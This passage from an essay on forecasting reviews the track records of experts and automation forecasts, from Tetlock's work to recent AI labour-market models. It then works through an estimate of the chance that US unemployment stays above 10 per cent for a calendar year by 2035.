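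*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own internal work. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours at 80 per cent reliability. The companies' figures are about 12 and 9 minutes, which are 133 and 177 times smaller. The 26.7 hours is a reconstruction from another index, not a METR measurement, and some internal requests may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the companies' figures. Those objections might explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a smaller but more direct test. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work, and none of them, including the two that lead its index of AI capability, met the standard it expects of an employee.

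The horizon also changes meaning as it grows. Cotra points out that nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, but a year-long project is mostly a collection of shorter tasks. AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of any length by dividing them up, and its usefulness would then jump at a point that the curve does not show. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project they are working on.

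Extrapolating a trend can therefore predict a measure's value on a given date, with a range, as long as the measure still works. To forecast an event, such as the year when firms stop hiring junior programmers, a forecaster must also know what value of the measure would bring it about. The programmers who wrote 17 times as many lines of code with AI released only 1.3 times as much software, so a forecaster who had predicted the lines of code perfectly would still have had to guess how much software they would release.

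## Finding what separated accurate forecasters from inaccurate ones

When a trend is no longer a reliable guide, forecasts depend on judgement, and some people judge better than others. The American psychologist Philip Tetlock studied why by recruiting forecasters first and then recording their predictions. This avoided the problem with studying famous forecasts, which people remember for being striking.

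### One big idea or many

*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), a Cato Unbound essay by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, summarises the study. About 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions. The project ran for almost 20 years, according to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*. Each question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, or above 3.25 per cent. Participants divided ten points among the outcomes, so 7, 2 and 1 meant probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent.

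Tetlock scored experts on calibration and on discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. He compared them with random guessing, rules that extended the recent trend in each case, and statistical models that predicted a quantity from past data. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives the combined scores (higher is better) from Tetlock's 2005 book.

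| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Experts who reason from one big idea ("hedgehogs") | −0.025 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Average expert | 0 |
| Experts who draw on many ideas ("foxes") | 0.015 |
| Cautious extension of recent trends | 0.035 |
| Statistical models | 0.07 |

The hedgehogs did worse than chance. The foxes beat the average expert but not the cautious trend rule. Education, experience, political leaning and access to classified information made no significant difference to accuracy. Famous experts did slightly worse than obscure ones, and hedgehogs did worse in their own fields than outside them.

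LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter summary of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* reports that hedgehogs predicted change too often and learned little from being wrong. Suppose a forecast fails and Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far evidence should shift a belief, implies that the expert's confidence in the underlying theory should fall from 80 to 50 per cent. At the average rates Tetlock measured, a fox's confidence would fall to about 62 per cent and a hedgehog's only to about 74. After a success, hedgehogs made 80 per cent of the correct shift and foxes 60 per cent, so a hedgehog who is right half the time will tend to grow more confident. Wiener behaved like a hedgehog when he concluded in the 1960s that events had borne him out.

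Tetlock adjusted the scores for boldness, difficulty and near misses, since hedgehogs make bolder predictions and might deserve extra credit when a spectacular one occasionally comes true. No reasonable adjustment raised the hedgehogs' scores to match the foxes'.

The economist John Cochrane's *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (Cato Unbound, 2011) makes a better defence. It argues that an economy is too complicated to model in full, because people react to one another's plans, so a few simple principles are the best guide to what tends to happen, other things being equal. This defence works for conditional claims, such as Ricardo's that machinery can reduce employment, but a forecast with a date also has to get the other things right. *Judging Judgment*, by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, adds that some formal models have beaten both experts and rival models, which is consistent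 with Tetlock's own result for statistical models.

Foxes also had a weakness. When Tetlock asked experts to imagine several futures in detail before forecasting, each one came to seem more likely, and the foxes' probabilities could add up to well over 100 per cent. This seems to have made their forecasts less accurate, while hedgehogs mostly dismissed the futures that did not fit their theory.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) object in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts in the study did. Many readers took the study to mean that experts know nothing. Tetlock is partly to blame, since his 2011 essay called the average expert "only a bit better than the proverbial dart-throwing chimpanzee".

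### Knowledge of the subject

Luu reached a similar view of big ideas from different material. The worst of the futurists he graded applied a few favourite ideas to every subject, knew little about the details, and kept the same method after it had failed. Kurzweil, for example, wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year each year, and expected the gain to exceed a full year within a decade. Luu puts the actual annual gain at the time at 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil also forecast ever-faster growth in computer performance when, as Luu recalls, chip engineers already expected the old gains in speed to end.

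By contrast, Luu's more accurate forecasters, such as Steve Yegge and the early leaders of Microsoft, knew their subjects in depth and tended to learn from their mistakes. This seems to conflict with Tetlock's finding that specialists did no better than other educated people. Luu attributes the difference to Tetlock's participants mostly making predictions outside their own fields, but that can't be the whole answer, because Tetlock compared specialists with outsiders and found them about equally accurate. The speed of feedback may matter more, since a software engineer often learns within months whether an idea works, while a specialist in foreign politics may wait years.

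But Luu's hand-picked sample can't show how many equally knowledgeable people, such as Simon and Minsky, forecast badly. Evaluating past forecasts doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has evaluated its projections for decades, yet they became less accurate when it stopped extending trends around 1980.

### Method, horizon and field

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. They also found that forecasts were too late as often as they were too early. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that in a closely related study for the US Defense Department, methods based on measured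 trends predicted timing better than opinion did.

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) report that 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those looking further. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the horizon on either side of the predicted year. In 2016, for instance, AI researchers expected a machine to write a good high-school essay by 2026. That forecast would succeed if the event happened between 2023 and 2029, so ChatGPT's arrival in 2022 would make it a failure for being too early. The window grows with the horizon, to nine years either way for a thirty-year forecast, so a narrower window can't explain why long forecasts did worse.

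Kott and Perconti's own results look far better. They collected 81 predictions about the military technology of 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the predictions from 0 for untrue to 1 for entirely true, and the average was 0.76.

Most of the difference probably comes from how Kott and Perconti scored the predictions. They counted a technology as available if anyone in the world had a fully tested prototype, sold it, or used it even experimentally by 2020. A prediction still counted as a success if the weapon arrived ten years early or no army bought it. They also left out vague predictions and ignored technologies the forecasters had failed to foresee. Without a baseline, nobody can tell how many of the 81 predictions already looked safe in the 1990s.

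Forecasters therefore seem to be much better at predicting what will exist than when it will arrive. The forum post *Futurism's Track Record* describes the same pattern and adds that futurists are poor at predicting which inventions will sell or how they will change society. The post is based on an impression from reading many old predictions rather than a count, but it fits the record on automation, where claims about employment fared worst.

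Accuracy also varied by subject. Kott and Perconti's forecasters scored 0.87 on technologies for gathering and handling information and 0.65 on those with physical effects, such as guns and vehicles. For Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations, Albright's panel judged about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Albright suggested that computing already had steady trends in 1967 that forecasters could extend.

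### Eleven automation forecasts compared

The table sorts eleven well-documented forecasts by type of claim, time horizon and method. Under method, "theory" means the forecaster derived the outcome mainly from one broad idea, "trend" means they extended recent progress, and "mixed" means they combined data with other reasoning. The American Interest faults mid-century forecasters for assuming that temporary conditions would last and for overestimating the speed of change. Other recurring errors were assuming that machines would take over every task and ignoring how demand might grow.

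| Forecast | Claim | Horizon | Method | Outcome | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1950: unemployment worse than the Depression | Employment | 10–20 years | Theory | False | Fast adoption |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion and new theorem | Capability | 10 years | Trend | False | Short boom extended |
| Simon, 1960: people keep working, in a different mix of jobs | Employment | 25 years | Theory | Mostly right | Fast adoption in offices |
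| Labor Department, 1964: limited use of computers in 36 industries | Adoption | 10 years | Mixed | Broadly right | None of the four |
| Triple Revolution committee, 1964: lasting joblessness | Employment | 10 years, by a generous reading | Mixed | False | Short boom and slump extended |
| National Commission, 1966: number of jobs in 1975 | Employment | 9 years | Mixed | Within about 1% | None of the four |
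| Nora and Minc, 1978: up to 30% fewer staff in banking and insurance | Employment | 10 years | Theory | False | Demand ignored |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1984: fewer factory jobs, no mass unemployment | Employment | About 15 years | Mixed | Right | None of the four |
| Rifkin, 1995: work runs out in every sector | Employment | Several decades | Theory | False after 30 years | Every task falls |
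| Hinton, 2016: no need to train radiologists | Employment | 5–10 years | Theory | False | Every task falls |
| Yang, 2018: a million truck drivers out of work | Employment | About 5 years | Theory | False | Fast adoption |

Three of the four mixed forecasts were right or nearly so, compared with one of the six based on theory. The sample is too small for this to be strong evidence that method matters. If method made no difference, at least three of the four successes would by chance be mixed forecasts about one time in eight.

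All seven failures in the table predicted dramatic change, and all four successes predicted moderate change. Someone who simply expected less upheaval than the failed forecasters did would have been right every time, whatever their method. This agrees with Tetlock's finding that hedgehogs predict too much change, but it means we can't use the table to tell good reasoning from a cautious temperament.

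Selection makes this worse. Every failed forecast in the table predicted too much too soon, whereas Fye and colleagues found errors in both directions about equally often. Overly cautious forecasts make poor anecdotes, so few people collect them. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics failed to foresee the collapse in telemarketing, and AI researchers in 2023 predicted that a famous mathematical problem would be solved 24 years later than it was. The error labels are also open to dispute, since anyone who assigns them already knows the outcome. Rifkin also ignored demand, as did the 1964 committee to some extent.

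The three cleanest successes offer more useful evidence. The Labor Department went through industries one by one, the Commission counted young people who were about to start work, and the Office of Technology Assessment studied particular kinds of machine. All three relied on specific facts they could check at the time. Three cases can't prove that this made them accurate, but their approach is close to what Luu found and to how Tetlock's foxes worked.

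### Skill over months and skill over decades

People can forecast well over short periods. From 2011, Tetlock's Good Judgment Project competed in a tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence services, with more than 200 questions on subjects such as oil prices and changes of government. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that the project won, and that its best methods for combining forecasts gave the actual outcome a probability above 50 per cent in 86.2 per cent of daily forecasts. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' performance in one year and the next, which suggests their accuracy was not just luck.

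AI systems now do about as well as professional forecasters on questions of this kind. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 their lead was 20 points.

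Neither result shows that people or machines can forecast decades ahead. The forum post *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that long-range forecasts "read more like opinion polls", because each depends on a long chain of conditions, any of which may change. Direct tests are rare, partly because governments may stop measuring what a forecast was about, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out. Testing AI systems on old questions can mislead, because a model may have learned the answers from its training data.

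The best available test is in a 2024 paper by Tetlock and colleagues. They asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The table shows the Brier scores at 25 years. Lower scores are better.

| Forecaster or rule | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
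|---|---|---|
| "Nothing changes" | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| The true average rate of change, known only afterwards | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Both groups beat both rules, including the one that used hindsight. Their errors grew with the horizon, but the nuclear specialists' error rose only from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25, while that of the "nothing changes" rule rose from 0.02 to 0.12, so the specialists' lead increased. Specialist knowledge improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but made no difference to those about borders, perhaps because the science of building a bomb is better understood than the politics of secession.

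These results are weaker than they look. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance of being accurate, and participants spent about a minute on each country. Only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, changed their nuclear status, so the specialists' advantage depends heavily on those three cases.

The study also found that most people who gave an event a five-year probability of 10 per cent or more raised it too little for longer periods. This mistake can spoil a long-range forecast even when the short-range one is good. If an event has a constant 20 per cent chance of happening in any five years, its chance of happening within 25 years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. The nuclear specialists came closest to the correct arithmetic.

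One rare event could also have reversed the ranking. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 5 per cent to nuclear war within ten years, while the others gave 13 per cent. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If one had, their Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. A good record from a quiet period is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster will foresee a sudden change.

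The 2022 Persuasion Tournament has already provided such a test for AI. Its superforecasters had built their records mostly on questions that resolved within about a year, and they did even worse than the specialists on the AI questions. Over three years in this fast-moving field, knowing the subject helped more than a record of general forecasting skill, but neither was enough to produce good forecasts.

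## Weighing theories against trends in an AI forecast

No forecasting method has a good record on every part of how AI will affect work. Extending a trend works well for predicting the cost and performance of machines, while theories of automation have been better at explaining which jobs shrink than at predicting when. A forecaster can split the question and use each method for the parts where it has worked.

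### The procedure

1. Word the question so that a stranger could settle it. Then split it into claims about capability, adoption and employment.
2. For each part, choose the method with the best record on that kind of claim.
3. Count similar past cases to get a starting probability.
4. Adjust for what is different now, writing down each difference and which way it pushes.
5. Combine the estimates, and give a range as well as a central figure.

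The best-tested way to forecast AI capability is to extend a measured series, with a margin of error that grows with the horizon. The Labor Department's 1964 industry-by-industry survey is a good model for forecasting adoption. Employment forecasts are safest when they start from the existing trend and use theory to correct it, since automation scores improved on the official projections in Atalay's comparison.

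"Will US unemployment be above 10 per cent for a year by 2035?" is a good test question because many grand forecasts make a similar claim. The answer may depend on whether "a year" means a calendar year or any twelve months. Unemployment averaged 9.7 per cent in 1982 and 9.6 per cent in 1983, but about 10.3 per cent in the twelve months from July 1982. Using calendar years leaves nine chances, from 2027 to 2035.

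### A starting probability from past alarms

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such situations. If an event has happened in *s* of *n* past cases and the forecaster knows nothing else, the chance that it happens in the next case is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The rule assumes that, before the forecaster sees any cases, every possible long-run frequency, from never to always, is equally likely. With no cases, the rule gives one half, and each case in which the event doesn't happen lowers the figure.

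Since 1950 there have been five main alarms about machines causing mass unemployment: Wiener's, the Triple Revolution committee's, the one over microelectronics around 1979, Rifkin's, and the one over robots and driverless vehicles in the 2010s. None was followed by a calendar year in which unemployment averaged above 10 per cent. Laplace's rule therefore gives a probability of (0 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 14 per cent, that such a year will follow the current alarm about AI.

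That calculation treats the five alarms as independent tests, which they probably weren't. Wiener and the committee worried about the same early computers, and the three later alarms were mostly about what cheap microprocessors made possible. If the five count as only two independent cases, the rule gives 25 per cent.

The rule also ignores how long each forecast ran. Yang's covered about five years and Rifkin's several decades, yet each counts as one failure. Counting years instead avoids this. No calendar year from 1948 to 2026 averaged above 10 per cent, which gives 79 cases and no successes. On Laplace's assumptions, the chance of nine more years without one is (79 + 1)/(79 + 9 + 1), or 90 per cent, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of at least one year above that level. This figure covers slumps from any cause, whereas the count of alarms covers only those caused by machines.

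The figures of 10, 14 and 25 per cent all come from the same period of American history. They differ because each uses a different reference class, the set of past cases to which the forecaster compares the new one. There is no formula for choosing the right class, so the best protection is to choose two or three reasonable classes before calculating and report every result.

### Why failed alarms hardly count against one theory

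Many people who worry about AI think this kind of counting misses the point. In their view, jobs vanish on a large scale only once machines can do nearly all tasks, because until then workers can move to the tasks that remain. Plenty of tasks remained in 1950, 1964 and 1995, so this theory predicted that those alarms would prove false. Mokyr and colleagues, who are not alarmists, explain the outcome of the Industrial Revolution similarly, saying that its machines could replace only a limited number of human activities. They find it "frighteningly plausible" that this time will be different, though they add that people have often said so before.

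A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to measure how much the failures matter. A theory's probability after an event is proportional to its probability before the event multiplied by how likely the event was if the theory is true. If the forecaster starts by giving three theories equal probability, their probabilities afterward are proportional to how likely the event was under each theory.

| Theory | Chance that an alarm fails, if the theory is true | Probability before | Probability after five failures |
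|---|---|---|---|
| Automating some tasks is enough to cause mass unemployment | 40% | 33% | Under 1% |
| Jobs vanish only once machines can do nearly all tasks | 95% | 33% | About 50% |
| New work always appears | 95% | 33% | About 50% |

The chance of five failures in a row is 0.4⁵, or 0.01, under the theory in the top row and 0.95⁵, or 0.77, under each of the other two. Multiplying each figure by one third and rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent gives the last column. The failures nearly rule out the theory that partial automation is enough, but they can't distinguish between the other two. Although the inputs are illustrative, this pattern doesn't depend on them.

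This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the record has refuted the "nearly all tasks" theory, but it does not support the theory, since its optimistic rival predicted the same failures. The theory also yields no forecast until someone estimates when machines will be able to do nearly all tasks. Most of the people who raised the alarms thought that point was close, and they were wrong each time. In 1982 Leontief wrote that "past experience cannot serve as a reliable guide" to technological change (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Automation and job loss*, 2016), but the next four decades looked much like the past. The failures are therefore evidence against claims that the point is near, and 14 per cent is a fair starting probability for a sixth such claim.

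### Workers and horses

Leontief's comparison of workers with horses is the most vivid case for the "nearly all tasks" theory. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a forum essay, points out that demand for horses survived several technologies that people feared would replace them. A horse could pull about 50 times as much along a canal as in a cart, but people moved so much more freight that demand for horses held up. The railway cut the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one in three years. But rail passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

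Someone who applied Laplace's rule in 1900, after two false alarms, would have given the next machine a 25 per cent chance of displacing horses. The next machine was the internal combustion engine, which could eventually replace them in nearly all their work. The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900 and three million in 1960, according to Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, as quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*.

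Leontief set out the argument most fully in a 1983 chapter, which Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. He held that a machine can in principle replace anyone who works by following specific instructions. He thought lower wages would only delay this, just as feeding horses fewer oats would only have delayed their replacement by tractors, because machines keep improving and people have to eat. He granted that services were absorbing workers, but thought this would slow once services made up "60, 70, or even 90%" of output, a range so wide that the claim has not failed yet.

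Economists often answer that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Horses had one too, but the work they did relatively best stopped covering the cost of keeping them. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but that did not prevent this. In a discussion under the essay, its writer suggests that shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time did not get cheaper too.

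The same discussion includes a simple model of the human case, in which firms divide their capital between equipment that helps people work and machines that work alone. If equipment earns a third of the income from assisted work, wage growth equals 1.5 times the productivity growth of assisted work minus half the productivity growth of the machines. If productivity grows by 2 per cent a year in assisted work and by 10 per cent a year in the machines, wages fall by 2 per cent a year. Wages avoid falling only if the productivity of assisted work grows at least a third as fast as that of the machines.

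The horse comparison has limits. Horses owned no machines and couldn't vote, and Leontief himself joked that the outcome would have been very different if they could have joined a political party. Their decline was also slow. In 1940, thirty years after horses had seemed indispensable, most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. And this is a single case, which people remember because it ended so dramatically. The comparison is good evidence that no economic law rules out permanent mass unemployment, but it doesn't show whether 2035 is too early.

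### The task model

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the model that most economists now use to study automation. They treat production as a list of tasks, each done by workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. Automation takes tasks from workers, but cheaper output raises demand for labour in the remaining tasks and new tasks appear, so total demand for labour can rise or fall. The worst case for workers is what they call a "so-so" technology, which is just good enough to replace people but saves so little money that it creates hardly any new demand.

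*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this kind that matches the split between capability, adoption and employment almost exactly. They wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to a company that sells AI. The table gives their three scenarios for 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
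| Share of those where people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks affected in practice | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of AI use that replaces people instead of assisting them | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Economic growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Unemployment passes 10 per cent only in the extreme scenario, and only if pay adjusts slowly enough. If pay adjusts very slowly, unemployment reaches 15.2 per cent. If pay adjusts at once, unemployment is 3.1 per cent, but pay in office and professional work is 42 per cent lower than it would have been without AI. A forecast of high unemployment can therefore be wrong even when automation greatly harms workers.

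AI affects only 30 per cent of tasks in the extreme scenario, which also complicates the "nearly all tasks" theory. Lasting mass unemployment might require machines that can do almost everything, but a year or two of mass unemployment requires only that people lose office jobs faster than they can retrain.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios, so nobody can score them as forecasts. Their model omits robots, which could take some of the jobs that office workers move into, and the fall in spending when people lose their jobs, which could deepen a slump. The scenarios differ little through 2027, so today's low unemployment is compatible with all three. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* also calls early findings weak signals, since the occupations most exposed to AI may be those where firms over-hired during the pandemic.

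### Models of explosive growth

Some economists expect much faster change, because AI could automate the research that improves AI. Normally new ideas get harder to find, so growth stays steady only if research effort keeps rising. If machines do the research, better technology in effect adds researchers, and the extra output pays for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth explodes if these feedback loops outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In its simulation, automating all software research and 5 per cent of other research is enough to produce a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years.

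Published growth figures vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI essayist, thought growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more by the end of the decade. The economists Korinek and Suh describe a scenario in which full automation takes 20 years and growth rises to 18 per cent a year. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI would add 7 per cent to world output over a decade.

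The main objection concerns weak links, the tasks that limit overall output. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, which means tasks substitute poorly for one another. With that value, if machines did a share *f* of all tasks instantly and at no cost, and people spread themselves over the rest, output would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*)². Automating 30 per cent of tasks this way would roughly double output, and automating 90 per cent would multiply it a hundredfold. Most of the gain comes late, when few tasks remain to limit output.

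This is why Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate how much automation contributed to past growth and use the result to project the effect of AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports their projection that output will be about 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* says that a million automated researchers help only if someone can divide the research into a million useful pieces, but it still finds an eventual explosion likely.

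Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not change their result if automation spreads across tasks quickly enough. The disagreement is therefore about speed, which past cases cannot settle because no rich economy has sustained double-digit growth. Even explosive growth would leave the unemployment question open. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing models in which machines do essentially all work, find that labour's share of income would fall sharply but that wages could rise or fall.

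### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slow change even if AI itself improves quickly. In a guide on their site, *AI as Normal Technology*, they write that before a better model can affect society, companies must build products, people must learn to use them, and organisations and laws must adapt, and that there is a limit to how fast each step can go. When asked what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look much like 2025.

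Software is the best test so far, because AI is furthest ahead there and few regulations stand in the way. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and taking responsibility for the result. AI has shrunk the coding and barely changed the other two. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that give notice of mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one company had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers, though companies may not answer candidly. Federal Reserve economists found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. That is a large effect, and it shows up in hiring, which layoff notices don't cover.

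*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. But the critic thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. The *AI 2027* team complains that Narayanan and Kapoor's theory offers no concrete scenarios for later years. The complaint is fair, because almost no outcome could disprove a theory of slow change that gives no dates. Narayanan and Kapoor did make one testable claim, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. AI systems had matched professional forecasters by the summer of 2026, so that claim could soon fail.

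### What the panels said in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute asked two panels for probabilities, which makes their answers easier to use. The first panel, described in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), ran in April and May. Its members forecast when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

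Those dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the median respondent thought 80 per cent likely. Without that assumption, the experts' even-odds date is when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 per cent, because 0.8 × 0.625 is 0.5. The experts put the conditional probability at 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so the even-odds date moves from 2050 to around 2057. The unconditional chance is about 20 per cent (0.8 × 0.25) by 2039, and lower by 2035.

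Other forecasters expect such AI much sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power fall in the 2030s, though definitions vary. Individual forecasters also revise their dates in response to news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks some who pushed their dates back in 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026.

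The panel has probably been too cautious about AI capability. Its experts expected the best AI to have a time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80 per cent reliability on METR's tests by the end of 2026. METR reported a time horizon of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

The other panel, 69 economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), gave an average probability of 14 per cent to a scenario in which AI by 2030 outperforms all software engineers and can run a company like a highly competent chief executive. If that happened, they forecast economic growth of 3.5 per cent a year by 2050 and unemployment of only 6 per cent. They expected the loss of work to show up instead as people leaving the labour force, with participation falling from 62.6 per cent of adults to 55 per cent by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall,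 or 10 million jobs, to AI.

The economists' forecasts differed mostly because they disagreed about the economy. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the finding that disagreement about AI capabilities accounts for only 5.2 per cent of the variance in those forecasts. Forecasters should therefore spend more effort on adoption and employment than on predicting when AI will match people.

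### Combining the estimates

Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario shows roughly what would have to happen for AI to push unemployment above 10 per cent. The table gives a judged probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do half of all tasks by about 2033 | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Firms use it on 60% of those tasks by 2035 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
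| Unemployment then averages over 10% for a calendar year | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| All three | 1% | 5% | 17% |

For capability, the measured trend deserves most of the weight over the next two or three years and less after that. The panels' forecasts should lower the estimate only a little, since forecasters have often underestimated AI's test results. The bar here, half of all tasks, is also lower than the panel's, because it amounts to about five-sixths of office and professional work rather than all of it. Models of explosive growth justify a higher upper estimate, but they have no track record to justify using them for the central one.

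Narayanan and Kapoor's account deserves the most weight on adoption, because firms have repeatedly taken longer to use new machines than forecasters expected. The task model is the best guide to what could happen to employment, but its results depend so heavily on how fast wages adjust that it supports a probability of about 50 per cent at most. The economists' forecast of 6 per cent unemployment would justify a lower probability.

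Multiplying the chain of guesses gives 5 per cent, and applying Laplace's rule to the count of past alarms gave 14. Both methods have serious weaknesses. The chain leaves out any route to mass unemployment that the forecaster didn't think of, and Laplace's rule uses no information about AI. Since neither method has a track record on questions like this one, averaging the two results is reasonable and gives about 10 per cent.

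An ordinary recession or another pandemic could also push the rate above 10 per cent. The earlier estimate of a 10 per cent chance from any cause is probably too high, because much of it comes from Laplace's assumption that slumps in almost every year were as likely as none. A common alternative treats a record with no events as if it contained half an event, which over 79 years of data gives a chance of about 6 per cent for the next nine years. If the chance of a slump caused by machines is 10 per cent, the chance of avoiding both kinds is 0.90 × 0.94, or 85 per cent, which leaves a 15 per cent chance of a year above 10 per cent by 2035. That total falls to 7 per cent with the lowest estimate for machines (1 per cent) and rises to 30 per cent with the highest (the 25 per cent from two independent alarms).

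A forecast of 15 per cent will have a Brier score of 0.02 if no such year comes and 0.72 if one does. Until the outcome is known, adoption is the number to watch, as it is the least likely step in the chain. If firms' use of AI grew fast enough to raise that step's probability from 20 to 40 per cent, the chain's estimate would double to 10 per cent.
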